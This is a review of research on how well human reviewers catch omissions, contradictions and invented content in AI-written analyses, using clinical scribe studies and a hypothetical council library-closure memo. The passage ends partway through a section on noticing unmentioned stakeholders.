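# How well human reviewers detect omissions and contradictions in AI-generated analyses

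## What reviewers are asked to find and how detection is measured

In human review of AI-generated analyses, a person checks a text written by a language model before anyone acts on it. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text on request. An AI-generated analysis weighs facts or options for someone who will make a decision, such as a memo on whether to close a public building or advice to a family doctor about a difficult patient. The reviewer may be the person who decides, or a colleague who reads the text first and can send it back.

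Many institutions treat human review as their main safeguard. Hospitals and surgeries, for example, now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a clinical note for the clinician to sign. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. Fox, Markham and colleagues point out in *One note in three* (2026) that this classification rests on the clinician's review, so it is poorly justified if clinicians miss much of what is wrong. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong or incomplete.

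Most measurements of how well people detect omissions and contradictions come from clinical documents, scientific peer review and software inspection. Few researchers have tested reviewers on policy or business analyses. Clinical notes record information more than they weigh it, so applying results about them to a council's or company's analyses requires some justification.

### Omissions, contradictions and added errors

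In a hypothetical case, a council deciding whether to close a library branch gives a language model a file of documents and gets back a memo in favour of closing. The memo's summary says all staff will keep their jobs, but its savings table includes savings from cutting six posts. The memo doesn't mention a letter in the file from a school that uses the branch. Neither the memo nor any document in the file mentions residents who have no internet at home.

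The summary and the savings table form a contradiction, meaning two statements in the same text that cannot both be true. This assumes that the six posts are filled and that the people in them have no other job waiting. If the posts were vacant, both statements could be true, so a careful reviewer would have to ask whether they are filled. The missing school is an omission from a source, which is something important that appears in the source material but not in the analysis. The missing residents are an omission with no source, which is an important consideration or affected group that neither the analysis nor its source material mentions. The school and the residents are both stakeholders, the people or groups whom the decision affects. An omission can also concern something other than a stakeholder, as it would if the memo had left out the cost of ending the lease.

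An added error, by contrast, is a false or unsupported statement in the text. If the memo said that the number of visitors was half of last year's, and nothing in the file supported that, the statement would be an added error. Researchers often call these errors of commission, or hallucinations when the model made something up. A contradiction always includes at least one false statement, but a reviewer can be certain that something is wrong without knowing which statement to remove.

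The reviewer has to check the memo against something different in each case. She can find the contradiction by reading the memo alone, but she will find out about the school only if she opens the file. The file doesn't help with the residents, so she has to think of them herself.

The definitions of omission depend heavily on the word "important". *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post by Reiter, a researcher who evaluates text-generation systems, contrasts translation with summarization. A translation should include everything in the original, so anything missing is a fault, but a summary leaves most things out by design, and someone has to judge which content the reader needs for the purpose at hand. Competent reviewers are therefore much more likely to disagree about whether an omission exists than about whether a number is wrong.

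### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 memos, of which 30 are flawed. She flags 15 of the flawed memos and 7 of the 70 sound ones. Her detection rate, the share of flawed texts she finds, is 15 of 30, or 50%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound texts she wrongly flags, is 7 of 70, or 10%. Of her 22 flags, 15 are right (68%). The council cares about the 78 memos she let through. Fifteen of those are flawed, about 19%, so her review has cut the risk of acting on a flawed memo from 30% to 19%, provided someone repairs or drops the ones she flagged.

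The detection rate alone is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill. A colleague who decided by tossing a coin would also flag about half of the flawed memos, matching the reviewer's 50%, but would flag about 35 of the 70 sound ones too. A colleague who flagged every memo would have a detection rate of 100%. Only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the reviewer's performance from guessing or flagging everything.

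When one method has both a higher detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate than another, the choice between them depends on costs. An LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's text, does poorly on omissions in its usual form. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's scribe study, compared two ways of prompting such a judge. One method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes, while the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The second method detects more omissions, but someone who has to pay for a doctor's time on each false alarm might still prefer the first.

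The share of flags that are correct depends on how many memos are flawed as well as on the reviewer. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, reads 1,000 memos, of which only 50 are flawed. She catches 25 of the flawed memos and wrongly flags 95 sound ones, so 25 of her 120 flags are correct, about 21%. She is as good at detecting flaws as before, but anyone acting on her flags will find that about four in five are false alarms.

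Some studies report the share of flaws found and others the share of flawed texts found, and the two can differ a good deal for the same reviewer in the same session. The library memo, for example, has three flaws. A reviewer who spots only the six posts and sends the memo back has found one flawed text out of one, but only one flaw out of three. If the model then corrects only the summary, the council gets a consistent memo that still leaves out the school and the residents.

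### Planted and naturally occurring errors

Researchers can count the errors a reviewer missed only if they know which errors the analysis contains. They can have experts list the mistakes a model made on its own, or they can plant errors themselves.

Natural errors are realistic, but it is hard to list them all accurately. Fox and colleagues wanted to use clinicians' notes as the answer key for scoring a machine. When they audited 98 of those notes against transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. With an answer key like that, a reviewer's apparent false alarm may be a real error that the key lacks.

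Another approach is to ask users what they notice. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected free-text comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing information and 5 about hallucinated or wrong information. The tool ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it missed some of the source notes. The physicians did notice gaps, at least when asked for feedback, but nobody counted what they missed, so the comments can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

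Planting flaws solves that problem but creates another. For their benchmark, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single flaw, and found that facts were hard to remove because the notes contained repetition. Of 1,791 facts in the clean notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. In most of the others, the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The planted omissions that pass this check are therefore more clear-cut than the ones a model produces in ordinary work, where a fact may still be partly mentioned under the wrong heading.

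A planted gap may be easier to find than a natural one, because the researchers chose a fact that clearly matters and the participants know they are being tested, or harder, because the researchers have repaired everything around it. An omission that no source reveals is even harder to plant. Somebody must first think of the residents without internet and then make sure that no document in the file mentions them, so the test can only contain gaps that a researcher thought of. Planted errors are better evidence for comparisons within one study, such as between omissions and added errors, than for the share of flaws that a particular office catches in normal work.

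### How often AI-written texts omit or contradict

Omissions were the most common kind of error in three audits of AI-written clinical notes. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), people read 11 scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes, and medical residents marked the errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 55 of 66 errors (83%) for one product and 33 of 61 (54%) for the other. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), researchers played 14 simulated consultations to five products and graded the notes against lists of key facts. On average, 26.3% of the listed facts were absent or wrong, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*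 (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), researchers gave transcripts to an older model with a one-line instruction and counted 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions.

The three audits are not fully independent. Anderson and colleagues reused simulated consultations and fact lists from their group's earlier work with ChatGPT, and their audit shares authors with both of the others. Grading against a list of expected facts may also inflate the share of errors that are omissions, because every listed fact is a possible omission, while an invention that matches nothing on the list is easier to overlook. That share also does not measure how often a text has a gap. A scribe that made only two errors a year, both omissions, would have an omission share of 100% even though its notes rarely had gaps.

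*One note in three* measures the share of notes written by AI scribes that contain errors. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the purpose, through three commercial products and got 565 notes. A language model then searched every note twelve times for possible errors. The 5,898 candidates it rated important enough went to two models from different companies, which were instructed to refute each one wherever a refutation was defensible. Another model decided the cases where the two disagreed. This left 618 verified errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Two doctors who judged separate samples blind upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

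Omissions make up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census, well below the 54% to 86.3% in the three audits. The scribes may differ, but the standard of review probably explains much of the gap. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those for omission. Reviewers can check the transcript to see whether a statement has support, but they can disagree about whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel was instructed to accept arguments that it did not. When Fox and colleagues gave the stricter model a more lenient instruction, to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged 96.5% of a sample of 115 notes, compared with 27.8% for the full panel. The two doctors also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The "one in three" figure therefore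 reflects a strict standard, and an ordinary reader might well find something to correct in nearly every note.

Omission rates for individual texts vary just as widely. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency medicine residents check 100 summaries that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from doctors' notes. Some summaries had omissions, 42% contained something invented, 10% contained an inaccurate statement, and a third had no errors. Fox and colleagues also cite counts by Asgari and colleagues, who had doctors annotate AI-written notes sentence by sentence, and by Taylor and colleagues, who asked physicians to assess AI drafts of their own notes.

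| Study | What the rate counts | Rate of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences of the transcript | 3.45% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, strict review by models | 15.4% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, physicians judging their own | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries | 47% |

The bottom figure is more than thirteen times the top one, and the difference in units alone could account for that. If a model independently dropped each sentence of its source with a probability of 3.45%, it would drop at least one sentence from an 18-sentence source 47% of the time (1 − 0.9655¹⁸ ≈ 0.47). With 100 sentences, the figure would be 97%. This calculation doesn't model what happened in either study, because real omissions cluster and real sentences differ in importance. Still, a vendor who quotes 3% and a critic who quotes 47% could both be describing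 the same performance.

Many of these omissions are minor. Williams and colleagues had a senior physician score the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67. Omissions are more worrying when models give advice instead of summarising. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had panels of physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They then used the ratings to assess advice from 20 recent models and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential to cause the patient severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

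This is the closest the clinical evidence comes to testing for omissions when there is no source text to check against. Answers are judged against what specialists think a good answer contains, which the question itself may not mention. For a simple urinary infection, that would include telling the patient when to come back, and a plan without that advice still reads well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was strict. Their automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it but not stated it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered test of six models on clinical advice, had a similar result. Average harm scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omission and were no higher than 0.61 for commission, though a model did the scoring there too.

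Omissions are not always the most common error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with visual and audio input recorded simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, 10 by omission and 36 by commission. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, which simulated handovers from the operating room to intensive care, incorrect statements were the most common of 18 errors, though the sample was only five notes. Both tasks had a fixed set of items to record, such as a drug's name and strength or the points on a checklist, so a missing item is hard to overlook. A memo to a council has no such set, so its errors are probably more like those in the free-form notes, but this is a guess.

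Fewer figures are available outside medicine, partly because researchers have paid more attention to hallucinations than to omissions. Reiter searched the 2025 papers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". He writes that researchers have also reported omissions as a serious problem in law, risk reporting and weather forecasts, but he knows of papers that rank them above hallucinations only in medicine.

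Contradictions have received even less attention. In the scribe census, one of the twelve searches looked for notes that contradict themselves. It returned 341 candidates, of which the panel upheld 26, about 4% of all verified errors. For example, in one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the splint as applied, and some of those notes contradicted their own plan section.

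*Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers* (Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori) used language models to compare paragraphs with abstracts in 1,994 ACL papers from 2020 to 2024. The share of papers with at least one inconsistent paragraph rose, with a jump between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But the sample also had more paragraphs per paper in 2023 (about 21.8, up from 17.5 in 2022), which gives a paper more chances to contain an inconsistent one. The share of inconsistent paragraphs within each paper also rose, so the increase may be real. Whether AI caused it is harder to say, because the study used three small models to estimate which paragraphs were machine-written, from signs such as predictable wording and a lack of personal voice. The measure is also looser than contradiction, since a paragraph counted as inconsistent if it strayed from the abstract's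 topic, even if it contradicted nothing.

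## Finding what an analysis left out of its source material

Suppose the council asks an officer to check the library memo against the file before the vote. To catch the missing school, she has to read the school's letter, decide that it matters, remember it while reading the memo, search the memo for it, and judge whether the gap is serious enough to send the memo back. If she had a 90% chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, she would report the gap only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real steps overlap, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a careful person can miss a lot without being bad at any one step.

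### How a reviewer can lose the school's letter

A reviewer may miss an omission because she never read the source material. She may not have been given the file, or she may have only twenty minutes to read two hundred pages. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where someone must verify an AI output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do so. The idea is based on Reddit discussions among nurses and other health workers, so it is a proposal about where review fails, and nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

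The time problem is easier to quantify. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, timed clinicians as they checked AI summaries against the source medical documents. Unaided, the clinicians took about 8.4 seconds per source sentence. The longest records used elsewhere in the team's work averaged 358 sentences, and at that pace one of them would take about 50 minutes to check. An office that adopted AI to save time is unlikely to spend that long on every document.

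Clinicians who review a note of their own consultation can check it against their memory of the visit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final notes for 200 real patient visits and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. The clinicians added details such as a patient's living situation or an earlier visit to a specialist, so they clearly do notice some omissions. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that someone had edited, and they had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't count the omissions that remained in the final notes. The council officer can't check the analysis from memory, because she never met anyone from the school.

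If she does read the letter, she has to decide that it matters, often before she knows what the memo contains. Reviewers don't always agree on what was omitted. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians judge whether each sentence in a source document was important and whether the summary covered it. The team measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same sentences and 0 when they share none. On transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, the clinicians scored 0.91 for importance and 0.91 for coverage, but only 0.72 for omissions, meaning sentences that were both important and missing. On hospital records the corresponding scores were 0.94, 0.92 and 0.85. Identifying an omission requires both judgments, so a disagreement about either can produce a disagreement about the omission.

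Disagreement about what counts as an omission can greatly change the measured miss rate. On the 15 transcripts that both clinicians labelled, the team's software missed 6.7% of the omissions going by one clinician's labels and 21.0% going by the other's. Two council officers could differ just as much over the file if one thinks the analysis should mention every group that wrote in and the other counts only groups with no alternative to the branch.

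Next, the officer has to remember the letter. Fox and colleagues listed the core facts that a good note of a consultation should include, and the lists averaged 25 to 33 items, depending on the collection. Few people could remember that many facts while moving from one document to another without writing them down, and a consultation is short compared with a council file. The officer may remember the letters from the pensioners' club and the residents' association but forget the school's simply because she read it first.

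Searching the memo is hard because the officer can mistake a partial mention for a full one. If the memo says that "local organisations" responded to the consultation, the officer might count the school among them. Fox and colleagues built clinical notes with similar partial mentions. In one, they removed an examination finding from its proper section but left a reference to it in the doctor's conclusions, and the note still read normally. The LLM judges they tested on such notes mostly did no better than chance. The researchers didn't test people on the same task, but a person skimming for a keyword could easily make the same mistake.

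One passage is enough to show that a memo mentions something, but an officer has to read the whole memo to confirm that something is missing. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team had this problem when reviewing ten findings that a panel of models had rejected. The physician saw only an excerpt of the note for eight of the findings, and the only two the physician declined to judge were among those eight.

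Finally, the officer has to decide whether the gap matters enough to act on. The letter might say that one class visits twice a year, or that the branch is the only library its pupils can reach. Even then the answer may depend on other documents, because a fact that looks trivial alone can look serious alongside another. The same physician graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations in under eight minutes and put a patient's two-day cough in the lowest category, while a model had put it in the highest. After reading the model's reasoning, the physician noticed that the patient also had findings in the calf, which together with a cough can point to a blood clot in the lung, and raised the grade to match the model's. The physician adopted the model's grade for 5 of the 15 facts on which they had disagreed. Some of those changes may reflect deference to the model, since the second look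 was not blind.

Specialists with time to think don't always agree either. Fox and colleagues cite a software vendor's study in which ten outside clinicians assessed whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the officer sends the memo back over the school, her manager may reasonably tell her the memo was fine.

### The CARE reader study

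Bedi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of people looking for omissions from a source. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of consultation transcripts and hospital records, along with a language model's summary of each. They marked every source sentence they thought was important but missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

The researchers randomly assigned each document to one of two conditions. In 38 reviews, the clinician worked without help. In the other 37, software called CARE highlighted source sentences it scored as important and probably missing from the summary, and summary sentences that seemed to lack support. Random assignment makes it less likely that one condition got easier documents, though with so few reviews some imbalance could remain.

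The clinicians marked 50.4% of the omissions without flags (95% interval 41% to 60%) and 60.3% with them (51% to 70%). All three marked more omissions with flags, but the one-sided test gave p = 0.08, so chance is still a plausible explanation for the rise. The reviews took about the same time, 11.4 minutes without flags and 11.3 with them.

The study's headline result is a larger increase, from 50.4% to 79.0% (72% to 85%), but it measures something else. Bedi and colleagues call it coverage, and it counts an omission as found if the clinician marked it or if the software flagged it. Without flags, coverage is just the clinician's own detection rate. With flags, it also includes omissions that the software put on the screen and the clinician never marked. The published percentages are enough to work out how the omissions divide in the reviews with flags:

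| Omissions in the reviews with flags | Share |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software and marked by the clinician | 38.0% |
| Flagged by the software but not marked | 18.7% |
| Marked by the clinician without a flag | 22.3% |
| Neither flagged nor marked | 21.0% |

The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians marked about two thirds of those. They may have left the rest unmarked because they disagreed that the highlighted sentences were important, or because they saw no need to mark a sentence that was already highlighted. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so either explanation is possible.

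The clinicians also found about half of the omissions that the software had not flagged (22.3% out of 43.3%), nearly the same share as they found without any flags. The flags apparently didn't make them stop searching for themselves, a common worry about such tools, although they knew that they were taking part in a study.

### How much the 50% figure means

The clinicians' false alarms make the 50% less impressive. Without the software's flags, the clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, and on average only 15.2% of those marks were on true omissions. The software produced 25 flags per review and was about as imprecise, at 17.7%.

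The timing figures suggest that a typical source had about 80 sentences, so the clinicians marked roughly 40% of them. Someone who marked 40% of the sentences at random would find about 40% of the omissions. By this rough calculation, which combines averages over documents of different lengths, the clinicians did only about ten percentage points better than random marking.

The "true omissions" in the study are labels from OpenAI's GPT-5, and a mark counts as wrong whenever it differs from the model's label, so the results don't show that the readers were guessing. When clinicians labelled a sample of documents sentence by sentence, their labels matched the model's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.80 on hospital records and 0.66 on transcripts, which is close to how well they agreed with each other. The marks in the reader study work out to an F1 of only about 0.23 against the model's labels.

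The different instructions may explain a lot of this. In the labelling exercise, the clinicians had to judge whether each sentence was important and, separately, whether the summary covered it. In the reader study, they marked whatever they thought was missing, which may have included anything they would have liked to see in a fuller summary. If so, the gaps that reviewers report depend heavily on the instructions they are given.

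GPT-5 labeled which source sentences were important, using a human-written summary of the same document as a guide. The transcripts come from ACI-Bench, one of the two public collections whose human-written notes all had material discrepancies in Fox and colleagues' audit. If the human author left out something important, GPT-5 could easily label it unimportant too, and a clinician who correctly marked it as an omission would be scored as raising a false alarm. The study therefore measures how far clinicians agree with GPT-5 about omissions, which is related to, but not the same as, how many real omissions the clinicians found.

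Bedi and colleagues also had GPT-5 check 70 of the summaries after editing. Editing had lowered the rate of omissions by about 12 percentage points in both conditions, with no difference between them. The flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no evidence that they made the final summaries more complete. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would leave little room for flags to help. This result matters most for the council, because it doesn't benefit if an officer marks the school's letter in the file but returns the memo unchanged.

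The study is small, and the three clinicians are co-authors of the paper. Their unaided detection rates ranged from 20% to 70%, so the average is a poor guide to any one reviewer's performance. Bedi and colleagues present the results as preliminary, and they ran the reader study with an earlier version of the software than the one they evaluate in the rest of the paper.

The clinicians had the source beside the summary, over eleven minutes, and instructions to look for missing content. An officer asked to "have a quick look" at the memo has none of these advantages. On the other hand, a whole letter from a school is probably easier to remember than one sentence in a medical record. Qualified people who are actively looking for omissions can still leave about half of them unmarked, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over.

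### When people leave out the same things

One way to decide whether an omission matters is to ask whether a competent person writing the same document would have included the item. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, applied this test at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians manually wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they worked through the same cases in a different order, editing drafts from a language model that the hospital had adapted to its own notes.

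The researchers then audited the 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This high detection rate comes from a single error, and the physicians had all written up the case themselves earlier in the session, so they didn't need to check a source to recognize it.

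For the six omissions, Song and colleagues looked at the notes that six physicians had written by hand. This gave 36 notes in which the missing item could have appeared, and 21 (58%) also left it out. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were "low-salience rather than safety-critical". They don't report whether the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts, so the audit provides no detection rate for omissions.

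The argument has some merit. If six doctors write up the same case and most of them leave something out, a reviewer who demands it may be asking for more than the job requires. For example, Fox and colleagues repaired a set of clinical notes so that each contained every fact on its list, but one of their methods still flagged a note for omitting the patient's age, 74. The physician on the team confirmed the omission but twice graded it as less than critical, and a reviewer who reported every gap of this kind would soon annoy her colleagues.

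But the test treats whatever people leave out as unimportant, and people also leave things out because they are busy or forget. The physicians in Seoul took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites a nursing finding that 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. It would be strange to conclude that half of patients' problems are unimportant. When an AI draft and a human note omit the same item, counting how often people make that omission can't show whether the item is trivial or is something important that both tend to miss.

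The 58% figure also means that the physicians included the missing item in 15 of the 36 notes. Song and colleagues pooled the six items, so we can't tell from the total how inclusion varied by item. Every physician may have left out three trivial items while nearly all of them recorded the other three, or the physicians may have been split on all six. In the first case, the AI drafts had three omissions worth fixing, and in the second, it's hard to say how many were worth fixing.

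A better test is whether the missing item could change what the reader does. If the next doctor would treat the patient differently after learning it, the omission matters even if every physician in the department forgets it. The council could apply the same test to the school's letter. Its officers may have written ten earlier memos on library closures without mentioning a school, but if councillors would vote differently on learning that pupils have no other library, all ten memos had the same fault.

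Reviewers can also introduce omissions. Three senior emergency physicians rated the Seoul notes on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The untouched AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, the edited drafts 4.23 and the handwritten notes 4.03. The edited drafts scored highest for conciseness, at 4.23 compared with 3.98 for the untouched drafts. The physicians who edited the drafts apparently cut more than they added. The differences are small, and the completeness gap between edited and untouched drafts was no longer significant when the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case. Guo and colleagues noticed something similar in real notes, where clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details about patients' social circumstances. An officer shortening a long memo could likewise delete the one sentence about the school.

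### Are omissions harder to find than added errors?

O'Kane and colleagues write that omissions may be particularly difficult because reviewers must recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. The LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested did have this weakness, and were much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

The few direct comparisons in people don't show the same gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative because the task and texts differed from those in their own audit of AI scribes. They conclude that people miss omissions too, "but not selectively".

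The CARE reader study allows a second comparison, though Bedi and colleagues didn't design it for this. Without flags, the clinicians marked 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the model had labelled as unsupported. These are different actions, and the 47% may be too high as a measure of detection, because a clinician who rewrites a whole summary will change some unsupported sentences without noticing anything wrong with them. It may also be too low, because a clinician may notice an unsupported sentence but leave it in after deciding that it does no harm. Still, these numbers don't suggest that omissions were much harder to find than unsupported sentences.

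| Study | Who reviewed what | Omissions found | Added errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians, AI-drafted messages to patients, planted errors | About a quarter to a third | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | Three clinicians, AI summaries, no flags | 50.4% | 47% removed or rewritten |
| Song and colleagues | Six emergency physicians, AI discharge drafts | Not reported | One invention, removed by five of six |
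| Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists, 200 reports with planted errors | 80.0% to 89.3%, all types together | Included in the same figure |

The last row comes from *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review of AI tools for radiologists. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. These rates are far higher than those in the other rows, but the task was probably easier. The fastest reader took 25 seconds per report, which is enough time to proofread a short text but hardly enough to check it against anything else. An omission that a proofreader can notice at that speed probably leaves a visible gap, such as a sentence that no longer makes sense without a "no", whereas the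 library memo still reads well without any mention of the school.

Added errors also vary in how easy they are to find, so it matters which ones a study includes. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two residents proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors and found only 39% and 28% of the left-right confusions. The intervals are wide, from 18% to 64% for one resident and from 11% to 54% for the other. These errors were visible in the text, but the wrong side reads as smoothly as the correct one. A study that compared left-right confusions with omissions of a patient's main diagnosis might well conclude that omissions are easier to find.

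The two kinds of error might be about equally hard to detect for someone who checks properly, because both require establishing that something is absent. If the memo claims that visitor numbers have halved, the officer can confirm that this is unsupported only by going through the file and finding no evidence for it. To confirm an omission, she has to search the memo instead.

Looking for omissions takes more work than looking for added errors because the file is much longer than the memo. The officer can look for added errors by checking each statement in the memo against the file, but to look for omissions she has to check each statement in the file against the memo. The hospital records in Bedi and colleagues' evaluation averaged 115 sentences and their summaries about 17, so a complete search for omissions would cover almost seven times as many sentences. With enough time, the extra work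 may not affect how many omissions she finds. With ten minutes, she could check most of the memo's claims but only a small part of the file, and she would probably miss more omissions than added errors.

If she doesn't open the file, she might still question the visitor numbers because they seem implausible or because she remembers last year's report, but she won't notice the missing letter. The clinicians in the CARE study had the source in front of them, and the physicians in Seoul already knew their cases. The common belief that people miss omissions more often may therefore be true of ordinary review, even though the studies don't show it. Settling this would require testing reviewers who decide for themselves whether to open the source.

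Omissions may also seem harder to catch than added errors because they are more common. Suppose a batch of AI-written memos contains 80 omissions and 20 added errors, a mix within the range of the scribe audits. If reviewers catch 30% of each, they will miss 56 omissions and 14 added errors. Anyone who looked only at the mistakes that surfaced later would count four missed omissions for every missed added error, and might conclude that the reviewers were worse at catching omissions, even though they caught the same share of both.

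## Noticing affected groups and considerations that no document mentions

No document mentions the residents who have no internet at home, so the officer will notice that the memo leaves them out only if she thinks of them herself. With the school's letter, she could at least remember what she had read.

Psychologists distinguish recall, producing an item from memory, from recognition, judging an item that someone else has produced. If a colleague asks the officer who the closure would affect, she may list only children, pensioners and staff, even though she knows it would also affect people with no internet at home and would say so at once if he asked about them.

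Groups are often missing from the documents because of how the evidence was collected. If the council ran its consultation through an online form, residents without internet had little chance of replying, even though their lack of internet is why they need the branch. A model could summarise the resulting file perfectly and still leave them out, and an officer with doubts about the summary would not find them by rereading the file.

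The four classic experiments on this problem measure parts of the task, such as how much people can list unaided and whether they can tell that their information is incomplete. They can't supply a detection rate, because none of them used AI-written text or involved reviewing an analysis for missing stakeholders.

### How much people can list unaided

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what matters to them in a decision they know well. In the first of three studies, MBA students imagined choosing a business school, as they had all done in real life, and wrote down every objective relevant to them. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, which included geographic location and the availability of electives. Finally, they matched what they had written to what they had ticked. A ticked item without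 a match was something they cared about but had failed to write down.

The 62 students who properly completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them. When they ranked their ten most important objectives, about four of the ten were ones they had forgotten to write down, and 71% had forgotten at least one of their top five.

| Who made the list | Decision | Items they called relevant | Items they had listed unaided |
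|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MBA students | Business school, already chosen | 13.6 | 6.0 (44%) |
| 70 executive MBA students | Business school, already chosen | 14.3 | 6.6 (46%) |
| 28 MBA students | Summer internship, not yet chosen | 14.8 | 6.8 (46%) |
| 12 company executives | Aims of a new software company | 39 | 14.2 (36%) |

Rushing does not seem to explain the students' omissions, because in the third study they did no better with a week to think, a reminder after about three days and encouragement to consult other people. Nor do they seem to have ticked anything plausible to look thorough. When Bond and colleagues later had the same students rate each objective from 1 to 9, the forgotten objectives averaged 6.8, close to the 7.4 for those the students had listed themselves and far above the 2.9 for a decoy that the researchers had added. The true share of objectives that people listed unaided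 is probably lower than the table suggests, because the matching was generous. For example, one student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for a chance to interact with senior managers.

The executives in the last row worked for Seagate, a maker of disc drives that was combining about a dozen software firms into one company. Keeney interviewed each of them for about an hour and then sent them a written list of their objectives to correct or extend. Each executive listed between 8 and 23 of the 39 objectives on the combined list, which the group later agreed represented what the company wanted.

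Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing for missing stakeholders, because Keeney sorted the objectives partly by whom they were for. Nine of the 12 executives named an objective for employees, seven for shareholders, six for customers and only one for society. The other 11 were experienced and had each spent an hour discussing their company's purpose, and Keeney had prepared questions about these groups for any interview that had barely touched on them. The figure for customers may be a little low, since he put aims such as understanding customers' needs under another heading.

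A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), identified two causes of incomplete lists. People don't think broadly enough about what might matter, and they don't think deeply enough within the range they do consider. An officer who thinks only about library users has the first problem and will miss the café next door. If she thinks about "residents" but not about how their circumstances differ, she has the second problem and would miss the people without internet.

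### Whether a gap in a list is visible

Bond's students started with a blank page, but the officer has a memo, and seeing which groups it covers might help her notice the missing ones.

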